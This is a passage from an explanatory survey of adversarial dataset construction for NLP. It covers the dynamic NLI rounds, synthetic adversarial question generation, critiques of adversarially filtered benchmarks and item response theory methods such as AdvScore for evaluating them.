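1. Each writer receives a paragraph and writes ten hypotheses, seeing the model's answer after each one. A hypothesis earns a bonus if it fools the model and passes the check in step 2.
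2. At least three other workers label the hypothesis without seeing the writer's label. The team keeps it if all three agree. If they don't, two more people label it, and four of the five must agree.
3. The team fine-tunes the model on everything this group has written so far, including hypotheses that did not fool it, and uses the new version in the next round.

Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, or 55 per paragraph. The team ran the three groups in parallel, at the same time of day, and completed each round in about 24 hours. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses in total, of which 7,684 passed the check in the group without a model, 7,102 in the fixed-model group and 6,911 in the updated-model group. The writers' success rate stayed roughly level against the fixed model and fell against the updated one.

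ANLI's error rates could have fallen because of changes in its writers as well as in its models, and this comparison helps separate the two effects. If writers had become much better with practice, they should have fooled the fixed model increasingly often. They didn't, so the falling success rate against the updated model probably reflects real improvement in the model, at least on these ten paragraphs.

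To measure that improvement independently, three of the researchers wrote 680 test items about the same paragraphs, and five outside NLI researchers wrote another 320, all without using a model. One item says that the head of a drum and the strings of a piano are similar because both vibrate. Fifteen crowd workers labelled each item, and the team removed the 21 items that nine or fewer workers labelled correctly. The team then collected five more labels per item to estimate human accuracy, which was 93.2%.

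The team then trained a RoBERTa model on each group's data up to each round, always starting from the version already trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER. For the first four rounds, the data written without a model gave the highest accuracy on the expert test, but that accuracy soon levelled off. By round 20, the updated-model data gave the highest accuracy, followed by the fixed-model data and then the data written without a model. All three differences were statistically significant.

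The best model trained on the updated-model data reached 84.4% accuracy. Wallace and colleagues report that this data led to 26% fewer errors than the ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy with the ordinary data. The updated-model data therefore closed somewhat more than a third of the remaining gap to human accuracy, even though it contained about 10% fewer training items.

An adversarial item cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because it took longer to write and check, so the team could have collected about 40 ordinary rounds for the price of 20 adversarial ones. Wallace and colleagues still considered the adversarial data better value, since more ordinary data was adding so little by then. That applies only to large collections. With a budget for just a few rounds, ordinary data was cheaper and more effective.

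### What changed in the hypotheses

Wallace and colleagues compared the three collections to find out why the adversarial data had helped. They cut the two larger collections to 6,911 items so that size would not affect the results.

| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
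| Similarity of each item to its closest match | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Syntactic complexity | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| High-overlap hypotheses labelled as entailed | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The clearest change is in complexity. In round 20, a writer without a model stated that Michael Faraday's mother was named Margaret, while a writer facing the updated model stated that Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts. The second hypothesis fooled the model, presumably because checking it requires counting relatives. Sentences in the updated-model group also became more complex from round to round, while those in the other two groups stayed about the same.

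The gain in variety is less impressive. The hypotheses in the updated-model group were 20% longer than those written without a model but contained only 8% more distinct words and 10% more distinct word pairs. The extra length could account for all of that increase. The similarity score, which measures how many word sequences an item shares with its closest match in the same collection, fell by less than two points.

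The results on artifacts are mixed too. A model given only the hypotheses was right 75.4% of the time on the ordinary data and 69.7% on the updated-model data. But the labels were also more evenly balanced in the updated-model data, where always choosing the more common label would be right 54.6% of the time, compared with 58.5% in the ordinary data. The model's advantage over this baseline therefore shrank only from about 17 points to about 15, so most of this artifact remained after twenty rounds against an improving model.

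The writers had more success reducing the word-overlap cue that HANS tests for. In the ordinary data, 54.2% of hypotheses that shared more than 90% of their words with the premise followed from it, compared with 41.5% of all hypotheses. In the updated-model data, the shares were 47.3% and 45.4%, so heavy overlap barely predicted the label.

### How much depended on RoBERTa

To test whether data written to fool RoBERTa also helps other models, Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT-XXLarge, a newer and stronger model, on the same three collections. It scored 69.1% on the expert test before this training, 83.1% after training on the data written without a model, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data.

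The order was the same for ALBERT as for RoBERTa, so the updated-model data was useful to a model that had not been used to collect it. But its advantage over ordinary data was only 2.7 points, about half of what it seems to have been for RoBERTa. A good part of the advantage for RoBERTa may therefore have come from fitting the data to that model's particular weaknesses. Most of ALBERT's improvement also didn't depend on adversarial data, since ordinary hypotheses about the ten paragraphs raised its accuracy by 14 points.

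### Why the two studies conflict less than they seem to

The expert test used new hypotheses but the same ten paragraphs as the training data. Wallace and colleagues also evaluated the round 20 models on independent data, using HANS and the part of MultiNLI whose genres are absent from MultiNLI's training data. Models trained on the three collections all scored about the same as the original RoBERTa. The improvement in reasoning about the ten paragraphs after twenty rounds did not noticeably extend to NLI in general.

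This agrees fairly well with the question-answering experiment, where adversarial data also brought no general benefit on independent tests. Kaushik and colleagues stopped after one round, and at that stage of the NLI study, models trained on ordinary data still performed better.

The two projects also differed greatly in how many examples they had per passage. Kaushik and colleagues trained on about three questions per passage, while the NLI models had about 700 hypotheses per passage by round 20. Even the first NLI round had 55 hypotheses per passage before checking, far more than the number of questions per passage in the entire question-answering collection.

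Adversarial data lowered scores on most of MRQA but did no visible harm on HANS or MultiNLI. The NLI models had already trained on hundreds of thousands of ordinary items, whereas many of the question-answering models had trained only on the new questions. The NLI team also checked every item and kept those that had not fooled the model. Both choices resemble changes that helped in the question-answering study, where the random sample did better than the questions that had fooled the model and worked best when combined with existing data.

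Wallace and colleagues hoped that repeating the process on many more passages would make models robust in general. Each of these ten passages took 1,100 hypotheses per group. At that rate, 10,000 passages would take 11 million hypotheses, or roughly $11 million at ANLI's price of about a dollar each. The cost would be much lower if training on one passage helped with others, but the results on HANS and MultiNLI showed little sign of this. Training on hundreds of varied passages might help more with new passages than training on ten, but the experiment could not test that.

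### Twenty rounds and the predicted stall

The results of the 20 rounds also seem, at first sight, to conflict with the theory of Shirali and colleagues, in which progress can stall after three models. Training on the updated-model data gave the best results only after the fourth round, and accuracy kept improving well beyond that.

However, the theorem describes a worst case and assumes that writers sample all of a model's mistakes in every round. In the experiment, writers produced only 55 hypotheses per paragraph in each round. Twenty such rounds may uncover fewer mistakes than one round does in the theory, so the later progress could simply reflect the time it takes to find them.

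Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data was beginning to level off, with the best model still almost nine points below human accuracy. This plateau might be the start of a stall like the one in the theory, where each new model loses something an earlier one had learned. RoBERTa might also have reached the limit of what it could learn from this kind of data. Testing each new model on the successful attacks from every earlier round would help distinguish these explanations, because old mistakes would be expected to keep coming back only under the first.

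### Letting a machine write more attacks

If useful rounds need many items, one way to afford them is to have a language model multiply the attacks that people have already written. Bartolo and colleagues tried this with the *Beat the AI* questions in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021). Their system works in four steps:

1. It takes a passage from Wikipedia.
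2. A version of RoBERTa picks out words and phrases that could be the answer to a question.
3. BART, a language model that generates text, writes a question for each answer. It has trained on the 30,000 adversarial training questions from *Beat the AI* and 10,000 ordinary ones from SQuAD.
4. Several question-answering models, trained with different random seeds, answer the question. The system uses their agreement to filter out doubtful questions or correct the answers.

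For step 2, the system considers every stretch of text in the passage $c$, up to a maximum length. It gives the stretch from token $i$ to token $j$ the probability

$$p(a_{ij} \mid c) = \sigma\left(\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{d} s_{ik}\, e_{kj}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $s_i$ and $e_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that represent the two tokens as a possible start and end of an answer, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The system normally keeps stretches that score above 0.5. Because it scores each stretch separately, it can keep overlapping answers such as "York" and "New York".

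The questions used to train a generator affect the style of the questions it produces. Given a passage about the actors who played the Master in *Doctor Who*, a generator trained on SQuAD produced a question about who portrayed him in a particular episode, while one trained on the adversarial questions produced a question about which of two actors had played him first. The harder style led to more mistakes. In samples of 30 questions, 90% of those from the SQuAD generator were valid, compared with 77% from the adversarial one, mostly because some questions no longer matched their answers. For a generator trained on both kinds of data, 93% were valid.

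Synthetic questions could not replace human-written ones. RoBERTa scored an F1 of 44.1 on the BERT set after training on about 88,000 synthetic questions from the combined generator, barely above its 43.5 after training on SQuAD. It scored 65.3 after training on both SQuAD and the human-written adversarial questions.

The synthetic questions were more useful when added to the human ones. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* reports a gain of 3.7 F1 points on the *Beat the AI* test questions and better results on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets. The MRQA result is encouraging, given how badly models trained on the fooling questions did on those datasets in the randomised study. But it can't be credited to the adversarial style alone, because the generator had also learned from ordinary questions and the model received much more training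 data overall.

Bartolo and colleagues also had crowd workers attack the trained models live. The workers fooled the model trained with synthetic questions 8.8% of the time on average, compared with 17.6% for one trained without them. This is stronger evidence of robustness than a score on a fixed set of questions, because the attackers could respond to the new model's weaknesses.

### Preparing for attacks that nobody has written yet

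Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, asked whether generating more attacks like those from one round could prepare a model for later rounds. They trained the language model T5 to imitate the attacks from ANLI's first round, then trained BERT-Large further on the imitations and tested it on rounds 2 and 3, which neither model had seen. They chose T5 because it was no better at NLI than BERT, so any improvement would not simply come from knowledge transferred from a stronger model.

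In the simpler method, T5 receives a premise and a label and writes a hypothesis to match. In the second, a small classifier guides T5. Before each new word, the classifier estimates whether the text so far fits the intended label, and the program adjusts T5 slightly to make that label more likely. The output often recombines parts of existing attacks. For example, T5 combined a real hypothesis about the population of Nassau County with another about the Crystal Mountain Resort to produce the claim that Crystal Mountain's population had increased from 2010 to 2016.

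The table gives BERT's accuracy on each ANLI test set. Guessing gives 33%.

| BERT's training data, in addition to SNLI and MultiNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks from round 1 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus copies with substituted words (TextFooler) | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus imitated attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| The same, plus imitated attacks with steering | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |
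| Real attacks from rounds 1 and 2 | 52.7% | 41.6% | 38.4% |

The imitations raised accuracy on the two unseen rounds by up to 11 points. TextFooler, a standard program that replaces individual words with similar ones, did not help on round 2 and hardly changed the result on round 3. On round 3, imitating the round 1 attacks worked about as well as training on the 45,460 items that people wrote for round 2 (last row). In a smaller experiment with just 1,024 real attacks to imitate, the simpler method reached about 36% accuracy on both later rounds.

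Still, 40% is only a little above chance, and part of the gain came from BERT starting below it. Sinha and colleagues also checked 100 examples from each method by hand and found that only 39% from the simpler method had the right label, compared with 78% from the steered version and 51% from TextFooler. BERT is unlikely to have learned much about inference from examples with mostly wrong labels. It may instead have unlearned some habits that had led it to the wrong answer on ANLI.

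Sinha and colleagues did not collect new attacks on their retrained models. The round 2 and 3 items targeted RoBERTa, so people who could see the retrained BERT's answers might well find other weaknesses. The team also tried its methods on the hate speech data from Dynabench, but the gain on later rounds was only about 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Training on the imitations also made BERT worse at ordinary NLI. Before any adversarial training, it scored 90% on SNLI and 86% on MultiNLI. Its scores fell to 82% and 77% after training on the real round 1 attacks, and to 75% and 66% after training on the steered imitations. The ANLI team had avoided almost all of this loss by training on ordinary and adversarial data together, whereas Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on one after the other.

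## Do adversarial test sets compare models fairly? (2021–2026)

Kaushik, Wallace and their colleagues studied adversarial items as training data. Researchers also use such items as tests and rank models by their scores. Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a test made of items one model got wrong is a poor basis for a ranking.

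### Being better or only being different

Bowman and Dahl agreed with the builders of adversarial sets that ordinary benchmarks no longer worked well. The best models had approached or passed human scores on all nine GLUE tasks. When the organisers of its successor, SuperGLUE, invited new tasks in 2019, they had to exclude most submissions because BERT already matched a majority vote of crowd workers on them. Yet experts could still easily find simple sentences that the top models got wrong, so the scores no longer reflected the improvements still needed.

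Their case against selecting items by a model's failures has four steps:

1. If one model scores clearly higher than another on a benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. The test therefore has to cover the full range of skills that the task requires.
2. A builder who keeps only the adversary's failures throws out the items that test what the adversary already does well. If the adversary never makes a mistake with negation, the test has no items on negation, and a later model that can't handle negation loses nothing.
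3. Every other model then faces only the adversary's mistakes. Any mistakes it makes elsewhere don't count.
4. A developer can therefore raise a model's score by making it err less often or merely by making it err on different items.

They also described how a developer could exploit step 4 by pretraining a new model on text that the adversary never saw, which makes the two models less likely to share quirks. The new model could then top the leaderboard without understanding language any better.

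Step 2 is too strong for most real datasets. An adversary rarely handles a whole skill perfectly, so selection usually makes a kind of item rarer without eliminating it. In the question-answering study by Kaushik and colleagues, for example, questions beginning with "when" became much rarer among those that fooled BERT, but some remained. But steps 3 and 4 don't depend on a skill disappearing completely, as a small calculation shows.

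Suppose models A and B each solve 800 of 1,000 items, and a builder keeps the 200 that A got wrong. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the sets of items that A and B get wrong, B's score on the new test is

$$1 - \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A|}.$$

The formula depends only on how many of A's mistakes B repeats. The table adds a weaker model, C, which solves 700 items.

| Model | Solved out of 1,000 | Mistakes shared with A | Score on A's 200 failures |
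|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 0% |
| B, if its errors are independent of A's | 800 | 40 | 80% |
| B, if it shares half of A's errors | 800 | 100 | 50% |
| C, if its errors are independent of A's | 700 | 60 | 70% |

If a test keeps only the questions that model A gets wrong, A scores zero. An equally good model B scores 50% if it shares half of A's errors, and 80% if it shares a fifth of them. If the test had kept the questions B gets wrong instead, B would have scored zero. A weaker model C that shares only 30% of A's errors scores 70%, which is 20 points higher than a B that shares half of them.

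Real models share errors. Trained on the same ordinary data, RoBERTa repeated about half of BERT's mistakes from ANLI's first round, even though it was the stronger model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two newer language models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option, and that accurate models do so more often than inaccurate ones. This finding doesn't show how many of their mistakes fall on the same questions, which the formula requires.

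### The defenders' reply

Kiela and colleagues discussed much the same problem in their Dynabench paper, also published in April 2021. They advised testing models on ordinary items as well as adversarial ones. This largely answers step 2, because a model that couldn't handle negation would lose points on the ordinary test.

Their remedy for steps 3 and 4 was to use several architectures together as adversaries. They added in a footnote that ANLI scores did not differ dramatically between models, so dependence on the adversary was "not necessarily a big problem yet". However, with the same ordinary training data, RoBERTa scored about three to seven points below BERT on the ANLI rounds that had targeted RoBERTa, although it beat BERT on SNLI and MultiNLI.

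The two sides were closer on live testing. On Dynabench, people attack each model's own weaknesses, so no model gains by differing from the one that earlier items were built to defeat. Bowman and Dahl also thought adversarial competitions could be healthy if the organisers compared how hard it was to write valid items that beat each of several systems. They proposed holding these competitions occasionally alongside an ordinary benchmark. Their objection therefore applies mainly to stored items, which most later researchers use because each live competition costs money.

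### How wrong answer keys pile up

Selecting a model's failures also selects mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have a wrong key and the adversary never happens to give the wrong answer that the key calls for. All 50 then count as failures and enter the test. How much of the test they make up depends on how many sound items the adversary also fails:

| Adversary's accuracy on the 950 sound items | Sound items kept | Faulty items kept | Faulty share of the test |
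|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

In general, if a share $\delta$ of the original keys is wrong and the adversary solves a share $q$ of the sound items, the faulty share of the test is

$$\frac{\delta}{\delta + (1-\delta)(1-q)}.$$

With the 95% adversary, a model that gives the true answer to every question scores only 49%. A better adversary makes this worse, as Shirali and colleagues had found for the training data of successive rounds.

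It is pessimistic to assume that the adversary never matches a wrong key, since it will match some by luck or by making the same mistake as the people who wrote the key. But a starting rate of 5% is modest for language tasks. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 20% of the items in several entailment datasets were significantly ambiguous. Some of this ambiguity comes from careless labels and some from legitimate disagreement, as in their example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American speakers would say it doesn't, but some regulators have argued that it does.

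Checking removes many faulty items, but the checkers need to be much more accurate than the original answer keys. If they catch 80% of the faulty items in the 95% case and wrongly reject none of the sound ones, 10 of the remaining 58 or so items (17%) are still faulty.

### Eighteen adversaries in turn

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much model rankings depend on the choice of adversary. They used each of 18 pretrained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, to filter the same four datasets. These were SNLI, MultiNLI, and two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They then ranked all 18 models on each filtered test.

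AFLite normally filters a dataset before the builder divides it into training and test items. Phang and colleagues wanted to change only the test, so they adapted the algorithm:

1. Fine-tune the adversary on a small sample of the training items, and store its vectors for the other training items and for the validation items, which serve as the test.
2. Train 64 linear classifiers on random samples of the stored training vectors, as in ordinary AFLite, and have them also predict the labels of the test items.
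3. Delete every test item that at least 75% of the classifiers label correctly, with no limit on the number. Delete the most predictable training items too, up to a fixed number.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the items that are left, until AFLite finds few predictable training items.

The test items never train the classifiers. For most adversaries, more than half of the test items disappeared in the first pass.

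The researchers also fine-tuned each of the 18 models on unfiltered training data and tested them on the examples left after filtering. They repeated the fine-tuning and the filtering three times and averaged the results.

Filtering lowered every model's score, and stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. On the complete MultiNLI validation set, most models scored between 80% and 91%. After the strongest DeBERTa model filtered it, scores clustered between 35% and 45%, and none was higher. Guessing would score 33%. On the two commonsense datasets, most models stayed far above chance even with the strongest adversaries. The weakest models improved slightly on three of the datasets as the adversary became stronger, perhaps because AFLite deletes the items the adversary solves, and a strong adversary solves some that a weak model's simple rules get wrong.

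The ranking of the models changed with the adversary. On SNLI and MultiNLI, strong adversaries scrambled the order. On the commonsense datasets, models that were strong on the full test still tended to rank higher, but their order was not consistent.

Part of this instability is ordinary noise. If 18 models lie within ten points of one another, neighbours are about 0.6 points apart on average. On a hypothetical test of 1,000 items, an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so many neighbours could swap ranks by chance. Phang and colleagues similarly noted that a strong enough adversary would leave only items on which every model guesses. The original order is also an imperfect standard, since the four best models on the full MultiNLI set were only 0.6 points apart.

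A model usually dropped several places in the ranking when it took a test that the same pretrained model had filtered, though the few weakest models had little or no room to fall. Noise can't explain this pattern, because random reshuffling would have moved some models up, and none rose. The adversary and the tested version were fine-tuned separately, so the penalty applies to the pretrained model and not just to one training run. Developers often build many systems on one pretrained model, and all of them could face the same penalty.

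In a 2022 workshop abstract with the same title, Phang, Chen and colleagues reported that model rankings can also become unstable when TextFooler creates the difficult items by replacing words. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) compared newer models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B, on full and filtered versions of ARC and two other tests. Some of these models also changed rank between the full and filtered versions.

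### Filters favour disputed labels

SNLI and MultiNLI have five human labels for each validation item, and their builders accepted an item only if at least three labels agreed. Phang and colleagues used these labels to see which items the filter kept. The table gives the average agreement among the labels.

| Validation items | MultiNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Left by the weakest adversary, a small MiniBERTa | 87.2% | 85.8% |
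| Left by BERT-Base | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| Left by RoBERTa-Large | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| Left by the strongest DeBERTa | 73.2% | 73.2% |

Items that dropped out in the first pass had an agreement rate of about 90%, whichever model was the adversary. The rate appears to be the share of labels that match the majority. If so, it can't go below 60% for these items, and a rate of 73% is less than halfway between that minimum and 100%. It corresponds to between three and four matching labels out of five.

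The comparison between strong models therefore depends on the items that people dispute most. This fits Le Bras and colleagues' finding that human accuracy fell when they filtered SNLI with stronger models. The labels can't show whether a disputed item is difficult, ambiguous or wrong, but if it is ambiguous or wrong, a higher score isn't evidence of a better model.

### ANLI and AdversarialQA re-tested

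AFLite selects from existing items automatically. To see whether human-written attacks have the same problem, Phang and colleagues ran models on the validation items of ANLI and of AdversarialQA, the dataset from *Beat the AI*. They trained the models only on ordinary data, using SNLI and MultiNLI for ANLI, and SQuAD for AdversarialQA.

On ANLI's first round, which had targeted BERT-Large, about half of the models scored at chance and the stronger ones scored well above it. On the second and third rounds, nearly all models except the largest DeBERTa ones scored at chance. RoBERTa-Large, which those rounds had targeted, scored well below chance. On AdversarialQA, questions written against stronger models were harder for every model tested, but almost every model scored above 20 F1.

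These results give less reason to doubt adversarial tests than the AFLite results do. The items were hard even for models that weren't used to collect them. The adversary scored lower than its general ability would suggest, but among the other models, better ones still tended to score higher. However, the 18 models included only two of the adversaries used to collect these datasets, and neither was as strong as the models that had distorted the rankings most in the AFLite experiment. Phang and colleagues therefore drew no firm conclusion about human-written attacks.

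### Why BERT-Large could still lead on HellaSwag

BERT-Large filtered HellaSwag's wrong endings and still scored highest among the models in the original paper. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the drop in rank that Phang and colleagues found, because the models were trained differently in the two experiments.

Phang and colleagues trained models on unfiltered items, so the models still had their old weaknesses when tested on filtered ones. For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned every model on about 40,000 questions that had gone through the same filter as the test. BERT-Large could learn whatever patterns the filter had left in the endings, and it was better at learning them than the weaker models it was compared with. Human workers had also replaced many of the endings that fooled it. Before those replacements, BERT-Large scored at chance on the ActivityNet questions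 even after training on filtered ones, so the training alone doesn't explain its lead.

The ANLI paper is useful here because it reports results with both kinds of training. When both models trained on the same data, including all three ANLI rounds, RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on rounds 2 and 3, by less than a point. Training on adversarial data had removed RoBERTa's disadvantage, but its lead was still smaller than on SNLI and MultiNLI. Most current language models are tested without such fine-tuning, so their situation is closer to the one Phang and colleagues studied.

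### Using several adversaries

Phang and colleagues suggested using more than one adversary, either by running AFLite with a varied group of models or by weighting items according to each adversary's results on them. They expected this to reduce the penalty on any one model but to require much more computing. They recognised that it wouldn't solve the problem of disputed labels, since filtering with every adversary they tried had favoured items with such labels.

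It could even make that problem worse, depending on the rule. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 items have wrong answer keys, and that two adversaries with independent errors each solve 80% of the sound items and never match a wrong key.

| Builder keeps items that | Sound items kept | Faulty items kept | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| one chosen adversary fails | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| both adversaries fail | 38 | 50 | 57% |
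| at least one adversary fails | 342 | 50 | 13% |

If the two adversaries share half of their errors, requiring both to fail keeps 95 sound items, and 34% of the test is faulty. Requiring more models to fail treats those models equally, since they all score zero, but it limits the test to items whose answer keys none of them match, including items whose keys are wrong. Keeping items that at least one adversary fails makes the test easier, but each adversary in the example would score 39% on it, so the two would correctly tie.

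If a benchmark keeps only the questions that every model in a large panel gets wrong, few may remain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the items. A builder who required all 15 to fail would have kept only 1.6%. In a small comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all missed the same six of 46 graduate-level science questions. The models may have learned the same misconceptions, or the questions may be flawed, and we can't determine which from the answers alone.

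Phang and colleagues advised researchers to test a wide range of models and not to use the adversary model's score as a measure of how hard a test is.

### New labels and the spread of opinion

The builder can collect more labels for disputed items and then either remove those items or change how they are scored. Bowman and Dahl described both options. A test can still include ambiguous language after ambiguous items are removed. In a multiple-choice question, one option can be debatable as long as all the others are clearly wrong, and a sensible model should choose the debatable one.

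The alternative is to have the model predict the distribution of labels that people give. Suppose 60% of people say that a premise entails a hypothesis and 40% say it leaves the hypothesis open. One model assigns these labels probabilities of 100% and 0%, and another assigns 40% and 60%. Ordinary accuracy counts only the first as correct. But the first is 40 points from the human split and the second only 20, so a score based on distance ranks the second higher. Phang and colleagues thought one could build a difficult benchmark this way, by picking out low-agreement items, collecting more labels for them and scoring models against the whole distribution.

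Five labels per item are too few to estimate how annotators split. If the true split is 60 to 40, a sample of five people has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and even 100 people leave an error of about five. Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 NLI items with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million at $15 an hour, on optimistic assumptions about speed. An adversarial test can be far smaller, which makes the cost manageable. The two calculated that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, while detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Difficult tests therefore have an advantage, provided the difficulty doesn't come from the labels.

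Scoring a model against the distribution of human answers also makes sense only when people can reasonably disagree about the answer, as they may about whether one sentence follows from another. If they disagree about a compound's boiling point, some of them are wrong, and a model shouldn't earn points for reproducing their disagreement.

### Item response models

Accuracy gives every item the same weight. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, estimates the quality of each item from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability that model $m$ solves item $i$ is

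$$P_{mi} = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty and $a_i$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A program chooses the values that best explain all the answers. If a strong model fails an item that most weaker ones solve, the program tends to give the item a low discrimination, so the failure has little effect on the strong model's estimated ability. That makes the method attractive for adversarial tests, where such items are common.

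Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, applied a version of item response theory with an extra term for guessing to 29 datasets. They used 18 pretrained models, each at five stages of fine-tuning. For every item, they calculated how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability at the level of the best model. A steep slope means the item can separate that model from a slightly better one. HellaSwag was among the three datasets with the steepest slopes, while SNLI and MultiNLI could hardly separate strong models any more. ANLI had many hard items, and WinoGrande was difficult for every model.

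HellaSwag's result is evidence that adversarial filtering doesn't always spoil comparisons. But a steep slope only means that an item separates models that do well on the dataset from those that do badly, and the dataset may not measure what its builders intended. The 2025 audit found that large models could answer well over half of HellaSwag's questions without the context. The slopes also depend somewhat on which models supply the answers. When Vania and colleagues left out the four strongest models, the results for most datasets hardly changed, but HellaSwag was among the five that changed most.

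Item response models can also find wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, gave each item a floor $c_i$ and a ceiling $d_i$:

$$P_{mi} = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big).$$

The ceiling is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model gives the official answer. The researchers fitted each item's curve twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the official answer, which suggests that answer is wrong.

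Land and Bikel ran this on 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgements of several strong models, rated 95% of the 200 items with the strongest signal as mislabelled. Because this final check also relied on models, it may have missed errors that strong models share. One model trained to score other models' answers agreed with the wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspected that it had seen the test data or been tuned too closely to the benchmark. The model would have an undeserved advantage on a test with many faulty items.

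Builders would do best to run this check before any adversarial filtering, because a strong model has failed every item that remains afterward. A low ceiling could then also mean that an item is too hard for all current models, as Land and Bikel acknowledge. The method gets no information from an item if all the models give the same answer. Land and Bikel set aside 8% of their items for this reason, most of which every model had answered correctly. A builder who filters against a large panel of models keeps only the few items that every model gets wrong.

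### AdvScore: comparing models with people

A good adversarial item should be hard for models and easy for people. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed AdvScore to measure this. They fit an item response model to answers from people and models together, and take the average ability of the better-than-average people, $\theta_H$, and of the better-than-average models, $\theta_M$. The margin of item $i$ is the difference in their chances of success:

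$$\mu_i = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_H - b_i)\big) - \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_M - b_i)\big).$$

The score adjusts this margin for disagreement among experts and for discrimination:

$$\mathrm{AdvScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i}{1+\delta_i}\,(1+\kappa_i).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the average deviation among the experts' estimated chances of answering correctly. The bonus $\kappa_i$ is computed from the area under the item's information curve, which equals $a_i$ when $a_i$ is positive, so $\kappa_i = 1 - e^{-a_i}$.

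Suppose an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5, and average ability is 0.5 for the skilled people and −0.3 for the skilled models. The people then have a 68% chance of solving it and the models 39%, a margin of 0.29. With $\delta_i = 0.1$ and $\kappa_i = 0.78$, the AdvScore is about 0.47.

Sung and colleagues compared four datasets using ten models, the newest from 2024. TrickMe contains trivia questions that people wrote against a live model, FM2 contains true and false claims, and Bamboogle contains two-step general-knowledge questions. The researchers built the fourth dataset, AdvQA, themselves. Trivia writers wrote 399 questions for it while watching the answers of several small models, and editors and players cut these to 182.

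| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin | Expert disagreement | Discrimination bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

One AdvQA question asks for the president of the country represented by the second letter of BRICS. People answered "Putin", while GPT-4 answered "Russia". The researchers also recalculated each test set's score as newer models came out. TrickMe scored highest in 2020 and then fell sharply, while AdvQA fell the least. The scores of FM2 and Bamboogle had been negative since 2022, meaning that models did better than people.

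Tracking a dataset in this way is useful because it shows when the dataset is no longer adversarial. AdvScore is weaker as a measure of individual questions. It puts people and models on a single scale of ability, so if $\theta_H$ is above $\theta_M$, every item with positive discrimination has a positive margin. The score therefore can't show that, within one dataset, some questions are easier for people and others are easier for models. Sung and colleagues report that every AdvQA question had a positive score, which is what this formula would produce.

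The penalty for ambiguity doesn't work as described either. The paper's example is "What is a capital of Georgia?", which can be answered correctly with either Atlanta or Tbilisi. The item response model would give this question a discrimination close to zero, which makes every expert's estimated chance of answering correctly about the same, so the penalty term $\delta_i$ is also close to zero. The question gets a low score only because its margin is close to zero. Even at its maximum of 0.5, $\delta_i$ lowers the score by only a third.

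AdvQA's human answers came partly from teams of trivia experts, while Bamboogle's came from crowd workers. Some of the difference between 0.31 and −0.21 could therefore reflect who answered rather than the questions.

### Items at the edge of a model's ability

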